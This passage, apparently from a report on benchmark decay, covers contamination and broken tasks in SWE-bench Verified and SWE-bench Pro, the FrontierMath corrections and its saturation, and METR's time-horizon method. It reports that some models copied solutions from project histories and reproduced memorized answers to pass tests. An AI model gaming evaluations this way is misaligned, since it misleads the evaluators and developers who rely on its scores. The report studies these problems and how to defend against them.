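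OpenAI also checked for leaked answers by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a requirement that the problem didn't state, which it appeared to have memorized from the software's release notes. OpenAI did not estimate how many points such memorization added to any model's score.

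On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI competes with those developers, so it had an interest in which tests they used, but the test problems are public, so anyone can check the flaws it described. The advice was not binding, and the US government's CAISI still used the test in its evaluations of May and July 2026. Epoch AI still hosts it with the label "Flawed".

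### A successor with the same weakness

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would switch its public dashboard to the new test. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while the old benchmark covered only one language. OpenAI had found leaked answers in the new test too, but fewer, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

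OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's software agents then examined these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. From these counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The estimate could be too low, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

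Some faults lowered scores and others raised them, so a user can't correct for them by simply adding or subtracting a few points. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken ones. Some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it.

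SWE-bench Pro kept the basic design of its predecessor. Both built tasks from the history of real software projects and graded solutions with tests that programmers had written to check one particular fix. OpenAI now blames that design for many of the faults and wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It has not named another public benchmark as a replacement.

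According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. Evaluators can't remove what a model learned in training, but they can stop this kind of leak fairly easily. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

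OpenAI told developers only to examine SWE-bench Pro results carefully, whereas it had earlier asked them to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified altogether. There appears to be no public tally of which developers have dropped either test. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, developers that kept SWE-bench Verified did not clearly make a mistake, because the recommended alternative, SWE-bench Pro, turned out to have similar faults.

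### FrontierMath's errors and its ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version was released on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

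Keeping a test private protects it from leaks but also makes its errors harder to find. Almost nobody outside Epoch AI could check FrontierMath the way outsiders could check SWE-bench Verified. The main exception was OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions.

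Epoch AI had withheld some solutions from OpenAI, so it could check whether access to the others gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign of an advantage, but with so few problems a modest one could easily go undetected.

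The corrected Tier 4 was useful for only about three months. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the company's new model had saturated it with a score of 98%. Tier 4 had only 43 problems left, so the model missed just one, and the benchmark could barely distinguish it from a better model.

Epoch AI already had a harder benchmark, which it introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. There is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes, although someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems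 (3%).

A test on which the best model solves two problems may separate models as poorly as one on which it misses one. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a formula for how much a single task reveals:

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the task's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function *φ* is largest when the two are equal, and falls as the task becomes too easy or too hard. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well developers or models already know the task. At 0.5, the task provides half as much information as it would if nobody had seen it.

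Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacing tasks becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write sufficiently hard ones. They expect too little investment, since whoever pays for a good test gets only part of its benefit. Their argument is plausible, but they assume that costs rise this way and support the assumption with pay data from a commercial platform for expert labour. FrontierMath Erdős is a partial exception, because its problems already existed and Bloom selected them from 652 candidates, but few subjects besides mathematics have a stock of hard, unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. AI has also made it cheaper to find errors in tests, and the reviews of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath both used it to flag faulty problems.

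### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon reflects how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

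METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 20% at a 16-hour task.

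Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the end of the range, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, its 50% horizon is eight hours with a *β* of 1 and 9.3 hours with a *β* of 0.9. METR (2026) reported that correcting the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

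Other reasonable choices can matter more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but only about seven without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference came from a few research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. In another check, METR counted the model as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the curve that fitted the data became steeper.

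Such choices have the greatest effect at the top of the range, where few tasks constrain the curve. The collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, people had completed only five under timed conditions. METR estimated the length of the rest, and 80% of such estimates are within a factor of about four of the true length. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

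The warning did not surprise METR, which was already building longer tasks in late 2025 (METR, 2025). In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even its expanded task collection "nearly saturated". But in August 2026 the tracker still listed that collection, version 1.1, as current, and METR does not appear to have published a replacement. Companies whose policies set thresholds for autonomous work may therefore lose this measure just as models approach those thresholds.

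### How to connect old scores with new ones

Evaluators can link two versions of a test through models run on both, as CAISI does for its overall scale. In this invented example, evaluators run models A, B and C on an old test and its replacement. Model D is no longer available, and model E came out after the old test closed.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
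| C | 70% | 50% |
| D | 65% | About 45% (estimated) |
| E | About 90% (estimated) | 70% |

The three shared models all score 20 points lower on the new test, so D would probably have scored about 45% on it. The estimate for E is weaker because E is better than any model that took both tests, and the 20-point gap can't hold for very high scores. A model with 85% on the new test would have to score 105% on the old one. Leaked answers can also make these estimates wrong. If D had seen some of the old answers and would otherwise have scored 55% on the old test, its estimated score on the new test should be 35%.

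METR did this with real models in January 2026, when it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. METR (2026) remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because their developers had withdrawn them, they needed different software or they had been well behind the leading models. The table shows five of the results.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
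|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

No single conversion from old horizons to new ones fits these models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an old horizon of 173 minutes, and METR did not measure it again. Its new horizon would be about 192 minutes if it had changed as Claude Opus 4.5's did, or about 268 minutes if it had changed as GPT-5's did. Both estimates are well within the uncertainty of the original measurement, but the first would put the model below a company's four-hour threshold and the second would put it above.

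Progress also looked faster on the new tasks. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old tasks. For the years before 2023, METR joined the two series by keeping the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR had also changed its testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and concluded that the software explained only a small part of the difference.

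The work needed to correct a benchmark depends on the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults that were fixed in January 2026. One was in the grading, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' saved answers, which works even for a model that its developer has withdrawn. The other was in a problem itself, so Epoch AI had to run models on the corrected problem, and it did so only for those that had scored over 10% on Tier 4.

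For the larger correction in June, Epoch AI ran a selection of notable models on the new version and kept the old one online. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old Tier 4 isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the new one, because part of the gap comes from the corrections.

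Benchmark scores can stop being comparable even when the problems stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave models better tools and higher limits for SWE-bench Verified, and their results improved significantly. Epoch retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Comparing a copied score from before the upgrade with a later one would be misleading, as it was with Perspective.

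### Who could act, and how quickly

| Test | What prompted the change | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Slow progress, then an audit that found bad tests and leaked answers | OpenAI, which had curated it | 18 months from release to withdrawal of support |
| SWE-bench Pro | An audit; for Artificial Analysis, copied answers | OpenAI and Artificial Analysis, each for itself | Under five months from OpenAI's recommendation to its retraction |
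| FrontierMath, all tiers | An AI-assisted review | Epoch AI, which controls the problems | One month from public notice to corrected version |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Saturation | OpenAI declared it; Epoch AI had just launched a harder test | 14 months from release |
| METR's time horizons | Too few long tasks | METR | 14 months from first results to the warning; no replacement yet |

Control over a test made it easier to correct. Epoch AI could change every copy of its test that mattered, while OpenAI could only advise people to stop using SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Nobody can withdraw a public test the way Jigsaw is closing Perspective, so public tests are harder both to retire and to lose.

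These changes happened too quickly to fit the strongest version of lock-in. Developers had a commercial reason to leave nearly saturated tests, and the organisations involved could afford long audits. Safety tests may be slower to change. MLCommons still described AILuminate as version 1.0 in June 2026, and a developer with a good grade has little reason to ask for a harder scale. Even in capability tests, people changed the problems more readily than the design, as with SWE-bench Pro.

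Leading models are replaced even faster. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held its place for about seven weeks. OpenAI supported SWE-bench Verified for roughly eleven times as long. A test named in a standard might therefore last a year or two, much longer than a leading model but well short of ISO's five-year review.

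A model can still serve as a reference after it loses the lead. AILuminate's rule is to use the safest small open models, not the most capable ones, so none of these changes in the lead required MLCommons to choose a new reference.
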